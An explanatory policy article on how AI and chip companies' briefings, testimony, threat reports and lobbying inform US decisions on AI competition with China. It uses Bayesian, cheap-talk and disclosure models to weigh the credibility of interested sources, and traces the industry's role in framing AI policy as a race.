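# How private companies' technical assessments influence government decisions on AI competition

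## What do companies tell governments about AI competition, and why do governments rely on it?

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, sent a letter on "American-led, democratic AI" to the US House committee that studies strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Two months later Yusuf Mahmood, co-author of a think-tank report on the US government's readiness for AI, cited the letter in written testimony to the same committee. In that testimony he also relayed accusations from Google, Anthropic and xAI that Chinese firms had improperly extracted abilities from their models.

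Artificial intelligence (AI) developers, chip makers, cloud providers and defence contractors routinely tell governments what AI systems can do, how strong foreign rivals are and which policies would keep a country ahead. Officials use this material when deciding which chips a firm may export, which models need testing and what the armed forces should buy. They rely on it largely because private firms built the technology. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 study by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, contrasts AI with nuclear technology, where government laboratories such as Los Alamos led, and with the early internet, which grew out of Pentagon research. By the study's figures, the United States houses about three quarters of the world's computing power for AI, and private owners hold almost 94% of the American share.

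Companies give governments threat assessments, technical information and policy framing. A threat assessment is a judgement about who could cause a danger, by what means and how soon. For example, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, testified at a Senate hearing in 2023 that AI would enable "many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". Technical information covers what a model, chip or data centre can do, and includes direct access to the technology. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let government testers try their models before release. Policy framing is the way a company defines a problem, which affects which responses look reasonable. In an essay about AI leadership in the year 2028, Anthropic presented export controls and curbs on copying as the way for democracies to secure "a commanding lead" over China.

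A company assessment, meaning a technical judgement that a private firm gives a government, often combines measurements, warnings and framing in one document, and an official has to separate them. Someone with the right equipment can repeat a measurement, but a warning about future attacks is much harder to test in advance. A framing is not strictly true or false, though it may rest on claims that are.

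### Terms and agencies

Most of the disputed claims concern frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. Training sets a model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The leading American developers mostly keep their models' weights secret. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model and run it, and its developer has no practical way to recall it. "Compute" is the processing power needed to train and run a model, and it comes from specialised chips.

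Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. American firms accuse Chinese firms of distilling American models in breach of the terms of service. A jailbreak is a way to get a model to produce output that its safeguards should block.

Export controls require a government licence before goods, software or technical knowledge can reach foreigners. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls. The department also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. CAISI began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration restructured it under its better-known name in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence"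 is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and it appears in that sense on the White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. Britain's equivalent of CAISI is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

In the White House, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, leads on technology, and the National Security Council coordinates defence and foreign policy. In October 2026 Trump added a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of it.

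### The channels

The route a claim takes decides who has a chance to contradict it.

| Channel | Who receives the material | What the public can usually find |
|---|---|---|
| Private briefings and meetings | The officials present | An official statement, if anything |
| Written comments on planned policy | The agency that asked for them | The full text, where the agency posts it |
| Testimony | Legislators, their staff and, in open hearings, everyone | The written statement and a transcript |
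| Published threat reports | Anyone | The report, without the user records behind it |
| Advisory boards and commissions | Fellow members and the sponsoring department | A final report, rarely the discussions |
| Procurement | Contracting and technical staff | The award, seldom the test data |
| Funded research | Readers of the study | The study, and often the funder's name |
| Staff who change employers | Their new colleagues | A biography |

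Private briefings leave the least behind. When company leaders met the Super Intelligence Force in December 2026, the public learned about deadlines for new internal safety teams and outside auditors because the White House announced them, as iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) related; the rest of the conversation stayed in the room. American law has protected some of this privacy on purpose. Under acts of 2002 and 2015, proprietary information that a firm shares with the Department of Homeland Security stays out of reach of freedom-of-information requests, and regulators may not use it against the firm. The aim is candour, since a company that expects a lawsuit will say less. The price is that no outside engineer can spot a mistake. (The 2015 act lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress had not renewed it a month later.)

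Written comments are the easiest channel to study afterwards. When the Trump administration asked for views on its AI Action Plan, the strategy it published in July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all replied, along with think tanks and trade bodies. Just Security, a law and policy journal, found that the submissions shared several themes, including energy for data centres, federal rules to override state AI laws, and export controls. A reply from the research institute IAPS (2025), which remains on a government website, combines the three kinds of input. IAPS put Chinese developers "only about six months behind" American ones, blamed weak earlier export controls, and warned that America must not cede territory. The first claim is an estimate that other analysts can recalculate, the second is a theory about causes, and the third is framing.

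Testimony lets legislators question a witness in public, but the witness may be repeating a company's claim. Mahmood's statement, for example, cites the accusing companies' own publications for their allegations of distillation, so treating his testimony as a separate source would count the same evidence twice.

In threat reports, companies describe how criminals and foreign states misuse their products. Anthropic issued two in 2025, in March and August, and Egan and colleagues relied on the company's reporting when they stated that people with few technical skills were using AI in sophisticated cyberattacks. Some firms also promise to notify governments privately. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), Anthropic's voluntary policy as of November 2025 committed it to tell a US government body when a model needed stronger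 protections than those of the company's second safety level.

Company staff sit alongside officials on government advisory bodies. A former head of Google, for instance, chaired the National Security Commission on AI. These bodies can still criticize the companies involved. The Cyber Safety Review Board, under the Department of Homeland Security, had members from firms such as Microsoft, Google and CrowdStrike. It examined a 2023 breach in which Chinese state-backed hackers read US government email held in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had published a mistaken explanation of the breach, and in April 2024 the board called the company's security culture "inadequate". But the board could not compel anyone to produce evidence, and companies grew reluctant to share information when it began examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. The Trump administration dismissed the board's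 members in early 2025.

Governments learn technical information from AI companies when they buy from them. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave leading AI companies $200 million contracts, and a buyer of that size sees demonstrations and documentation that the public does not. Companies can also inform officials by funding studies that officials read, though this works more slowly. Readers can check a study's acknowledgements for company funding, since these normally disclose who paid. Egan and colleagues, for example, thank Founders Pledge, a charity.

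AI companies also employ former officials to lead their policy work. The Stanford FSI podcast episode *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* featured the heads of national security policy at both firms. OpenAI's Sasha Baker had been acting under-secretary for policy at the Pentagon, and Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra had coordinated the Biden administration's strategy for technology competition with China from the National Security Council staff. Neither career implies anything improper, but officials who talk to either of them hear a company's case from someone who knows how the government weighs such cases. Smaller firms and university groups can seldom match that experience.

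### Who knows what

Information asymmetry exists when one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other cannot easily observe. AI firms and governments each have information that the other lacks.

The companies' largest advantage is that they can work with new models before any outsider can. As of November 2025, US officials saw an unreleased model only if its developer agreed. OpenAI and Anthropic routinely gave CAISI and UK AISI early access. Egan and colleagues found no explicit mention of sharing with the government in the documents that accompanied Google's Gemini 2.5 and xAI's Grok 4, although xAI had signed an agreement under President Biden. They also reported that one frontier developer had received legal advice against helping the government assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because the results might expose it to liability.

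Companies also run their own evaluations and choose when to publish the results. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google promised to report on its systems' capabilities. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro the following year, it published a brief summary three weeks after launch and the fuller safety evaluation more than a month after. Companies also keep user logs, the records of what customers type and what the model answers. These logs are the main evidence for misuse and distillation, but outsiders usually see only a summary of them. Chip makers know how their products perform under load and who has ordered how many, and they compete with foreign rivals' chips in the market, so they start with much more information than an official who must rule on an export licence.

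Governments hold classified intelligence on foreign programmes and weapons. A company cannot tell on its own whether its model's answer to a nuclear question would help a bomb maker, because the knowledge needed to judge is secret, so Anthropic has worked since early 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of the American nuclear stockpile. Governments can also test models themselves, as CAISI did in September 2025 with models from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer.

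Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, also lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The government carried out 17 industrial assessments under it between 2018 and 2024. In an October 2023 executive order, Biden used the act to require regular reports from developers of powerful AI models. Critics objected that he had stretched a defence law to cover peacetime regulation, and Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The act's authorisation lapsed in September 2025. The US therefore relies on voluntary disclosure partly by political choice, not only because companies have a technical lead.

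Some facts are unavailable to both sides. Chinese developers may keep their best models to themselves. "It is quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good," Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). He offered this as a possibility and gave no evidence that such models exist. Estimates like the six-month lag therefore compare only models that people outside China can examine. American firms also lack information about one another. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published after the company paused some of its work in September 2026, complained of having to make safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

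AI developments are hard for anyone to predict. In 2022, a group of domain experts and forecasters put the chance that an AI system would officially win gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad at between 2.3% and 8.6%, and a Google system did. Companies have better data on their current models than anyone else, but it is much less clear how much this helps them predict what rivals or attackers will do in two years.

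### What governments can find out for themselves

Concern about governments' dependence on companies for technical assessments of AI predates ChatGPT. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that states build their own permanent capacity to measure AI. Jess Whittlestone was at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at Anthropic, so the proposal came partly from a company. Governments would test deployed systems for harms, follow research through publications and benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), and judge how mature particular abilities were. The proposal was modeled on face recognition work by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which in 2019 evaluated more than a hundred systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Outside contractors could help, but governments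 would set the aims and keep the core data.

Whittlestone and Clark predicted that without such a scheme, the gap in knowledge between industry and government would widen, surprises would lead to hurried laws, and companies would pay for measurement that suited their commercial interests. The forecast is hard to judge because governments adopted part of the idea through CAISI and UK AISI, which both test models. Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to examine what any customer could buy, and expressly did not ask for privileged access to companies' internal work. That premise has held up poorly, because much of what officials now want to know concerns models that are not yet on sale.

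Government funding has stayed small, at least in Washington. Egan and colleagues put CAISI's funding for fiscal year 2025 at $10–20 million, out of just under $1.1 billion for its parent body, NIST. The range is wide because Congress had set aside up to $10 million, and a federal fund for modernising government computers had promised another $10 million that NIST would ordinarily have to repay. UK AISI received an initial $134 million and was to receive $88 million for fiscal year 2026. The European Union's AI Office began with $54.2 million and employed more than 100 experts.

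Low government pay makes the problem worse, because people who can design a good test of a frontier model can also help build one. The best-paid post under NIST's budget heading for AI evaluation paid $164,000 a year, while a comparable job at OpenAI paid $200,000 to $370,000 plus equity. The CNAS study recommended $59.2 million a year for CAISI, including $34.2 million for a proposed staff of 100 and $5 million for compute.

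CAISI has been useful despite its low budget. In September 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic credited it and UK AISI with finding weaknesses in their defences against jailbreaks. That work depended on the companies' cooperation, and CAISI's position has since become less secure. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But by November it had $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, and no permanent leader, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The administration had hired and fired one director within days in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its findings on models, which removes one of the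 few public ways to check a company's claims.

Control over the centre has been moving towards the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in October 2026 that three senior officials would move there. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that political staff might soften findings to please the industry, while others thought proximity to the president could bring the centre attention and money. Meanwhile, the administration has asked the companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact signed in September 2026. The companies are to hire the outside auditors, and the administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance.

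Some national security professionals describe the same weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) surveyed a group of them, from former under-secretaries to retired senior officers. In their written answers, some complained of "dependence on industry voices" and of a policy community badly placed to tell hype from technical fact. These are individual comments from people who have received company briefings, and the institute did not report what share of respondents agreed.

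### How much companies publish

Published threat reports are the only channel on which American and Chinese firms have been compared. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (December 2025) reviewed thirty AI companies in the two countries. It found that 60 per cent of the American firms and none of the Chinese firms published detailed information on novel risks involving their products, services or customers. The think tank concluded that American practice was far more transparent and accountable.

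The count shows that public evidence about AI misuse comes almost entirely from American companies. An official in Washington who wants to know how criminals exploit a Chinese model will find little information from its maker. The review is weaker as a comparison of accountability, because it measured publication, which is only one way for a company to be accountable, and because it appeared under an initiative whose declared purpose is to argue that the "open world", led by the United States, must win the AI race.

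Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require providers of generative AI that detect illegal content or misuse to stop it, correct the fault and promptly inform the authorities, according to the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's survey of reporting practices. Earlier rules on deepfakes impose a similar duty. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) judged that such obligations gave Chinese companies a stronger baseline than Western companies on some indicators. The nearest American equivalent in 2025 was a California law under which reports of critical incidents go to the state's emergency services. The Chinese rules do not guarantee that companies comply, but the Chinese government may well receive accounts of incidents that no Chinese company has published. The US government could obtain such accounts from American companies only by asking.

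## When should an official believe a company that gains from being believed?

A company can profit from a warning and still be right. An official who ignored every source with a stake in the matter would lose most of what outsiders can learn about unreleased models. A warning is more credible if the company would have been unlikely to give it without a real threat.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, turns this into arithmetic. Suppose an official sees a 30% chance that a foreign group is preparing AI-assisted attacks on power companies. A security firm then warns that the group is doing so. The firm would give this warning with probability 0.9 if the threat were real and, because alarm brings in customers, with probability 0.6 if it were not. After the warning, the official should put the chance at

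(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 39%.

In 100 such cases, the firm would warn 69 times and be right 27 times. Suppose instead that the firm is just as good at spotting real threats but warns falsely in only one in ten cases where there is no threat. The chance that a warning is right then rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%.

The difference comes entirely from the false alarms, and expertise does little to make up for them. Even if the alarmist firm never missed a real threat, its warning would raise the official's estimate of the probability of a threat only from 30% to 42%. Its silence, however, would be quite informative. If a firm that warns so readily says nothing, the official's estimate should fall from 30% to about 10%.

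In practice, the official doesn't know the figure of 0.6. They could work it out from a long record of past warnings, but companies have been warning about frontier models for only a few years, and many of their warnings concern events that have not had time to happen. So officials mostly have to estimate a company's false-alarm rate from its incentives and from what it would lose by being wrong. The starting figure of 30% may also come from earlier company briefings, in which case the official is counting the same source twice.

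### Claims that nobody can check

Economists use the term cheap talk for a message that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver cannot verify. A company comes close to this when it predicts in a private briefing that a Chinese rival will catch up within a year. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel worked out how much such talk can convey when the two sides want somewhat different things.

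In the simplest version of their model, the severity of a threat is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The company knows the severity and the official does not. The official wants a response that matches the severity, while the company wants one that is higher by a fixed amount, b, the company's bias. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wanted.

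The company's reports cannot stay both exact and honest. If the official took every figure at face value, a company with a bias of 0.05 that saw a threat of 0.40 would report 0.45. The official would learn to subtract 0.05, the company would add more, and the figures would become meaningless. Reports can remain credible if they are rougher, with the company saying only which interval the threat falls in and the official responding with the middle of that interval.

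At the boundary between two intervals, the company must be indifferent between the two responses, or it would shift its report. Its preferred response there is the boundary plus b, so that value must lie halfway between the two intervals' midpoints. Each interval must therefore be 4b longer than the one below it. If the shortest has length x, then N intervals have a total length of Nx + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since x must be positive, 2N(N−1)b must be less than 1, which limits how large N can be.

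With a bias of b = 0.05, three intervals give 0.6 and four give 1.2, which exceeds the limit of 1, so the company can send at most three distinct messages. The shortest interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or 0.133, and the next two have lengths 0.333 and 0.533, so the boundaries fall at 0.133 and 0.467. The same calculation for other biases gives the following results, where uncertainty is the variance of the official's error.

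| Bias b | Most messages possible | Lowest message covers | Highest message covers | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0 to 0.023 | 0.737 to 1 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.133 | 0.467 to 1 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 1 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | The whole scale | The whole scale | None |

Reports of high threat are the vaguest. If a company with a bias of 0.05 calls a threat severe, the true level could be anywhere in the upper half of the scale or a little below it, but if the company calls a threat minor, the official can place it quite precisely. A company with a small bias still conveys a lot of information, so a modest commercial interest is a poor reason to ignore its reports.

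The company's bias hurts the company too. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that both sides prefer the more informative outcome in this version of the model, because the company is also harmed by a badly aimed response. But an uninformative outcome is always possible. If the official expects the company's statements to be meaningless and ignores them, the company has no reason to say anything meaningful, so the official's expectation proves correct.

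Another of Wolitzky's examples suggests that questions with only a few possible answers are worth asking. In it, the threat can take only the values 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. A company with a bias of 3/16 would still exaggerate, since reporting the next value up gets it closer to what it wants. But a company with a bias below 1/8 tells the truth, because even the smallest exaggeration would leave it further from what it wants. Whether a model completed a particular attack in a test is a question of this kind, because the company cannot exaggerate the answer slightly.

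In the other example, a seller wants a sale whatever the truth is. A buyer learns nothing from hearing that a product is good, but can learn which of two products is better, since the seller gains equally from either sale. With two goods of random quality, this comparison raises the chance of a purchase from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same logic, a company that always wants officials to worry may still rank two dangers honestly. Wolitzky notes that the result is fragile, because even a slight preference between the two answers can determine which one is given. A company that sells cyber defences would have such a preference if one of the dangers were hacking.

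### Facts that a company can prove

Companies can prove some of what they tell governments, for example with a certified test result or a signed order for chips. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the theory of such evidence to Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981), who assumed that an informant could withhold facts but could not lie about them. Under some conditions, the informant gains nothing by withholding facts.

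Suppose a model's safety score runs from 1 to 10, every score is equally likely, and the developer wants the official to think the model is safe. If all developers stayed silent, the official would assume the average, 5.5, so any developer with a 6 or better would publish. The official would then assume that a silent developer had a score between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so developers with a 4 or a 5 would publish too. This continues until only developers with a 1 have nothing to gain from publishing. An official who understands this will assume that a silent developer has a 1, so developers with higher scores have a reason to publish even if no law requires it.

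The argument depends on the official knowing that the company has a score. If the company might not have run a test, its silence could mean a bad result or no result, so a company with a bad result can pass for one that never ran the test. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of Alberto Gonzales, a former US attorney general who told a Senate hearing that he had forgotten so much that even senators from his own party were perplexed. Some ten years later, his motives were still unclear. On a scale from 0 to 1, if the official thinks there is an even chance that the company ran the test, a company that did run it will hide any score below about 0.41. If the official is 90% sure, it will still hide scores below 0.24.

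A company can also make sure it has nothing to disclose. The developer whose lawyers advised against helping the government assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks could have done this. Officials can be misled in a similar way when they do not know how many tests a company ran, since a developer that ran twenty can show only the best five.

Proving a claim costs money and exposes a company to lawsuits and imitation. If these burdens cancel out the benefit of raising the official's estimate by 0.1, the company will withhold every score below 0.2, and the official cannot tell whether it is avoiding the burdens or hiding a bad result. While Google's fuller safety evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Pro was still unpublished, an official applying the theory strictly would have assumed the worst, but an outsider could not have distinguished bad results from a shortage of staff.

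A company may withhold evidence because it contains user logs the company has promised to protect, or details of a software flaw that would help attackers if they got out. Officials can then infer very little from the company's silence about what the evidence would show. Officials with security clearances can look at some of this material privately, but legislators and outside engineers cannot, and a company with weak evidence can give the same reason for withholding it.

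### Asking more than one company

An official who lacks the expertise to infer that a company is withholding unfavourable facts can get help from the company's opponents. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed this in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). Suppose a company shows an official only the facts that favour its position. Another party will supply the missing facts if it has them and prefers the decision that a fully informed official would make. The official can then reach that decision without being especially astute. Nvidia and Anthropic, for example, have given Washington opposing advice on selling chips to China, so each has a reason to supply facts the other leaves out.

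An official can rely on opposing parties to bring out the facts only if they can prove what they say and at least one of them gains from the truth. When all the well-informed parties want the same thing, none of them has a reason to reveal a fact that hurts their case. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all told the Trump administration that AI needs more energy for data centres. They may well be right, but all three need electricity, so their agreement adds little evidence.

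Vijay Krishna and John Morgan found something similar for cheap talk in *A Model of Expertise* (2001). An official consults two biased experts in turn, and the second hears what the first said. If both want to push the response in the same direction, the official does no better than with the less biased one alone. If they want to push it in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, and an extended debate with rebuttals can sometimes reveal the whole truth.

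It also matters whether the experts hear each other. In one of Wolitzky's examples, two experts report separately, and the official can respond to any disagreement with an outcome both dislike. Neither gains by lying if the other is honest, since a mismatch hurts both. An agency could try this by collecting written answers from rival firms before either sees the other's, and delaying both firms' applications if the answers conflict. This works only if both firms know the facts and have not agreed on a story beforehand.

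In the power company example, two warnings raise the official's 30% to about 49% if the two alarmist firms reach their conclusions independently. If the second firm has only read the first firm's report, the figure should stay at the 39% it reached after the first warning. AI companies are often less independent of each other than they look. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026), a CNAS study based partly on confidential interviews with companies and officials, describes circular financing deals among the main players. Anthropic trains its models on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, so it buys from one of its direct competitors.

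### Who gains from which mistakes

A company's business model gives an official some idea of which way its assessments will err. Gertz and Kilcrease report that Nvidia had revenue of $130 billion in its 2025 financial year and a gross margin of 75%. The Chinese market is large enough to attract any chip company, whatever the effect on America's lead. Developers of closed models, whose weights stay secret, have much less secure profits. Within months of a launch, a rival releases a better model and someone gives away an open-weight model of comparable quality. Investor documents projected that Anthropic would become profitable in 2028 and OpenAI in 2030. Such companies gain if officials come to regard free alternatives as dangerous.

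The table below lists each group's temptations, inferred from how it makes money. Their inclusion does not mean that any particular company has acted on them.

| Company | Errors it profits from | What false claims could cost it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sellers | Overrating foreign chips, so that export controls look futile; underrating the military value of their own | Stricter licensing and less trust from export officials, though past sales stand |
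| Developers of closed models | Overrating the dangers of open-weight and foreign models; underrating faults in their own | Cautious business and government customers; investors' trust; possible liability for harm, where the law is unsettled |
| Developers of open-weight models | Underrating misuse; overrating the harm that restrictions would do to national competitiveness | Quick embarrassment over technical claims, since anyone can test the model; few direct contracts to lose |
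| Cloud providers | Overrating future demand for computing power; underrating misuse by foreign customers who rent chips | Idle data centres if they build for demand that never comes; government contracts after a security failure |
| Defence contractors | Overrating enemy systems and the readiness of their own | Failed trials, cancelled orders and a poor record in later bids, though secrecy can delay all three |

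Many companies fit more than one category. Google designs chips, rents out computing power and sells models, so a warning that hurts one part of the business may help another. A company's incentives also depend on its customers. Gertz and Kilcrease expect businesses and governments to demand more safety than consumers do, because mistakes do them more harm. A developer that sells mainly to banks therefore has more to lose from hiding a fault than one that earns most of its money from advertising.

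The penalties in the right-hand column apply mainly to statements that someone can later show to be false. A witness who knowingly lies under oath risks a perjury charge. But it is hard to prosecute a company for forecasting that a rival will catch up in two years, and by the time the forecast fails, the policy it supported may have been in force for two years. Liability can even make companies less candid, and it is unclear how far American courts will hold developers responsible for what their models do.

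### Statements against interest

Officials should believe a company more when it speaks against its own interest, and Bayes' rule explains why. Suppose a chip maker wants permission to export, so it would like officials to think highly of foreign chips. The official sees a 30% chance that a certain foreign chip is poor. The company would call the chip poor half the time if it is poor, and 5% of the time if it is good. An admission that the chip is poor raises the official's estimate to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.035), or about 81%. That admission is stronger evidence than a report from the security firm, which reports 90% of real threats, even though the chip maker admits the truth about a poor chip only half the time.

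The cheap-talk model leads to the same advice. A company is most precise when it speaks against its own interest, as when one that profits from alarm is reassuring or one that profits from calm gives a warning.

A company's apparent sacrifice may not be a real one. A company can concede a small point to win trust on a larger one, or give up sales it lacked the computing power to serve. It can also ask for regulation that it can afford but smaller competitors cannot. Anthropic presumably lost revenue when it withheld its Mythos model from general release in April 2026, but the decision also showed every potential customer how powerful the model was. If the chip maker in the example had a hidden reason to belittle the foreign chip and would do so falsely 40% of the time, its admission would raise the official's estimate only from 30% to 35%.

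A company's sacrifice is good evidence for its claim only if the company would have refused to make that sacrifice if the claim were false. To judge that, an official needs to know what the company gave up, whether it could have used what it gave up, and who gains if the government acts.

### Help for officials who already agree

Lobbyists spend much of their time with people who already agree with them, which is puzzling if their aim is to persuade or to buy votes. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, collected evidence of this habit going back to a 1963 study of American trade policy. They also doubted that money explained much, since one careful analysis of farm groups' donations implied that legislators were practically giving their votes away, at an extra $180 for a vote on the 1985 farm bill and $130 for one on the 1990 bill.

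Hall and Deardorff explain lobbying as a subsidy. Influencing policy takes effort, and a legislator has limited time and staff to divide among several issues, some of which matter more to them than others. A lobbyist who supplies research, political intelligence and labour reduces the effort needed to make progress on one of those issues, so the legislator does more work on it without changing their opinions. Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a matching grant because it is useful only when the legislator works on the issue too. This also helps explain why think tanks with no money to donate and no voters to mobilise get so much access.

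The theory that lobbying subsidises the work of sympathetic legislators changes what an official should worry about. A legislator who already favours export controls may receive accurate chip counts and well-drafted amendments from a company that favours them too. The controls then advance faster than they would have, while causes without a wealthy sponsor wait until staff have time for them. Neither fact-checking the company's claims nor weighing them by Bayes' rule protects against this, because the help works without deceiving legislators or changing their beliefs.

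Hall and Deardorff wrote about Congress and accepted that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds. It is less clear how well their theory fits executive agencies, because an export official must apply legal criteria and cannot drop a case for lack of interest. But agencies are also short of staff, and one as poorly funded as CAISI has to rely on whatever help it can get.

### Capture through information

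Regulatory capture means steering public decisions towards an industry's interest. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In AI, the concern is mostly about information. Companies can fund the research, own the data and computing power others would need to repeat it, and submit more technical material than an agency can review. Yew and Judge argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that suit the companies.

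The best available measurement only partly supports this account. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten US federal agencies. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked samples by hand. If companies were swamping regulators with evidence, their comments should have contained the most evidence.

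At equal length, public comments from businesses cited the fewest sources, while those from trade associations, governments, civil society groups and universities cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mainly on websites. Businesses were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work, but 64% of their own research that they cited had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. Tran and colleagues concluded that public comments alone showed little sign of capture.

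Trade associations, which usually speak for industry, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so companies may leave the documented argument to their associations. The study also left out reports attached to comments, where a company might put its data. Counting citations also misses the information that gives companies their advantage. When a developer describes its own unreleased model, it has no source to cite that the agency could check.

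It is also hard to show that comments change anything. Tran and colleagues cite research in which well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules, but they also cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mention a comment to reject it and protect the rule in court. Even when a rule matches what a company asked for, the company may have been right, or the agency may have planned to write the rule that way anyway.

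Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) uses the risk of capture to argue against new technology laws, which it says tend to entrench the largest companies. Those companies are organised and have a great deal at stake, while the harm from a bad rule is spread thinly over everybody else. Agencies without enough expertise turn to the industry for guidance, and the resulting rules suit the firms that gave it. Dickinson would rely instead on general law, such as the rules on fraud and negligence, which courts apply case by case.

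This is a serious objection to creating a regulator that depends on the companies for its facts, but it is less helpful for decisions that governments cannot leave to the courts. A country has to decide whether to license a chip export before anyone knows what the buyer will do with the chips, and a later lawsuit cannot bring them back. Declining to act also favours some company, which has just as much reason to supply arguments for inaction.

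Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, shares the doubts about a central regulator and proposes that the government instead license several private bodies to oversee AI developers. Developers could opt in, and those that met the required standard would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. With several overseers instead of a single agency, a government could compare their methods and results. But overseers that compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient, and Ball proposes safeguards against this race to the bottom. To license and supervise the overseers, the government would still need people who can recognise a bad safety test without asking the company that ran it.

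## What part did companies play in framing AI policy as a race with China?

Race framing means describing AI policy as a contest between the United States and China that one side will win. Since 2017 American companies have used it to ask for government money, looser regulation, and either tighter or weaker export controls. The framing also came from a Chinese government plan, which caused the first alarm, and from American officials, who had their own reasons to worry about China.

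*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in Transformer, gives a detailed history that is critical of the companies. It is based on a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors. Transformer discloses that its main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded two of the research institutes that influenced American policy on chips.

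### From a Chinese plan to an American commission

In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. People in American technology and defence noticed at once. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a sponsored article in The Atlantic describing a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race.

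The same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly began telling US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that would match capable people at most intellectual tasks, and the original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs. Altman reportedly argued that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. A New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz made the claim public, and Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) covered the investigation on 6 April. According to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, officials asked Altman for his source and he answered, "I've heard things." One official who looked into the matter concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions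 From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a Chinese programme.

Futurism takes the official to mean that Altman made the story up, and Kanchwala describes an attempt to deceive. The official's quoted remark is narrower, because a seller can believe the rumour behind a sales pitch. The failed search also doesn't prove that no secret programme existed. But Altman had made a specific factual claim to people who could check it far better than he could, and they found nothing to support it. Most later statements about the race have been too vague to check in this way.

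Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, used the framing publicly in 2018, when the Senate called him to testify about privacy after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. A political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Zuckerberg warned of a strategic threat from Chinese technology companies and argued that America would fall behind if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. His argument gave the senators a reason to regulate lightly.

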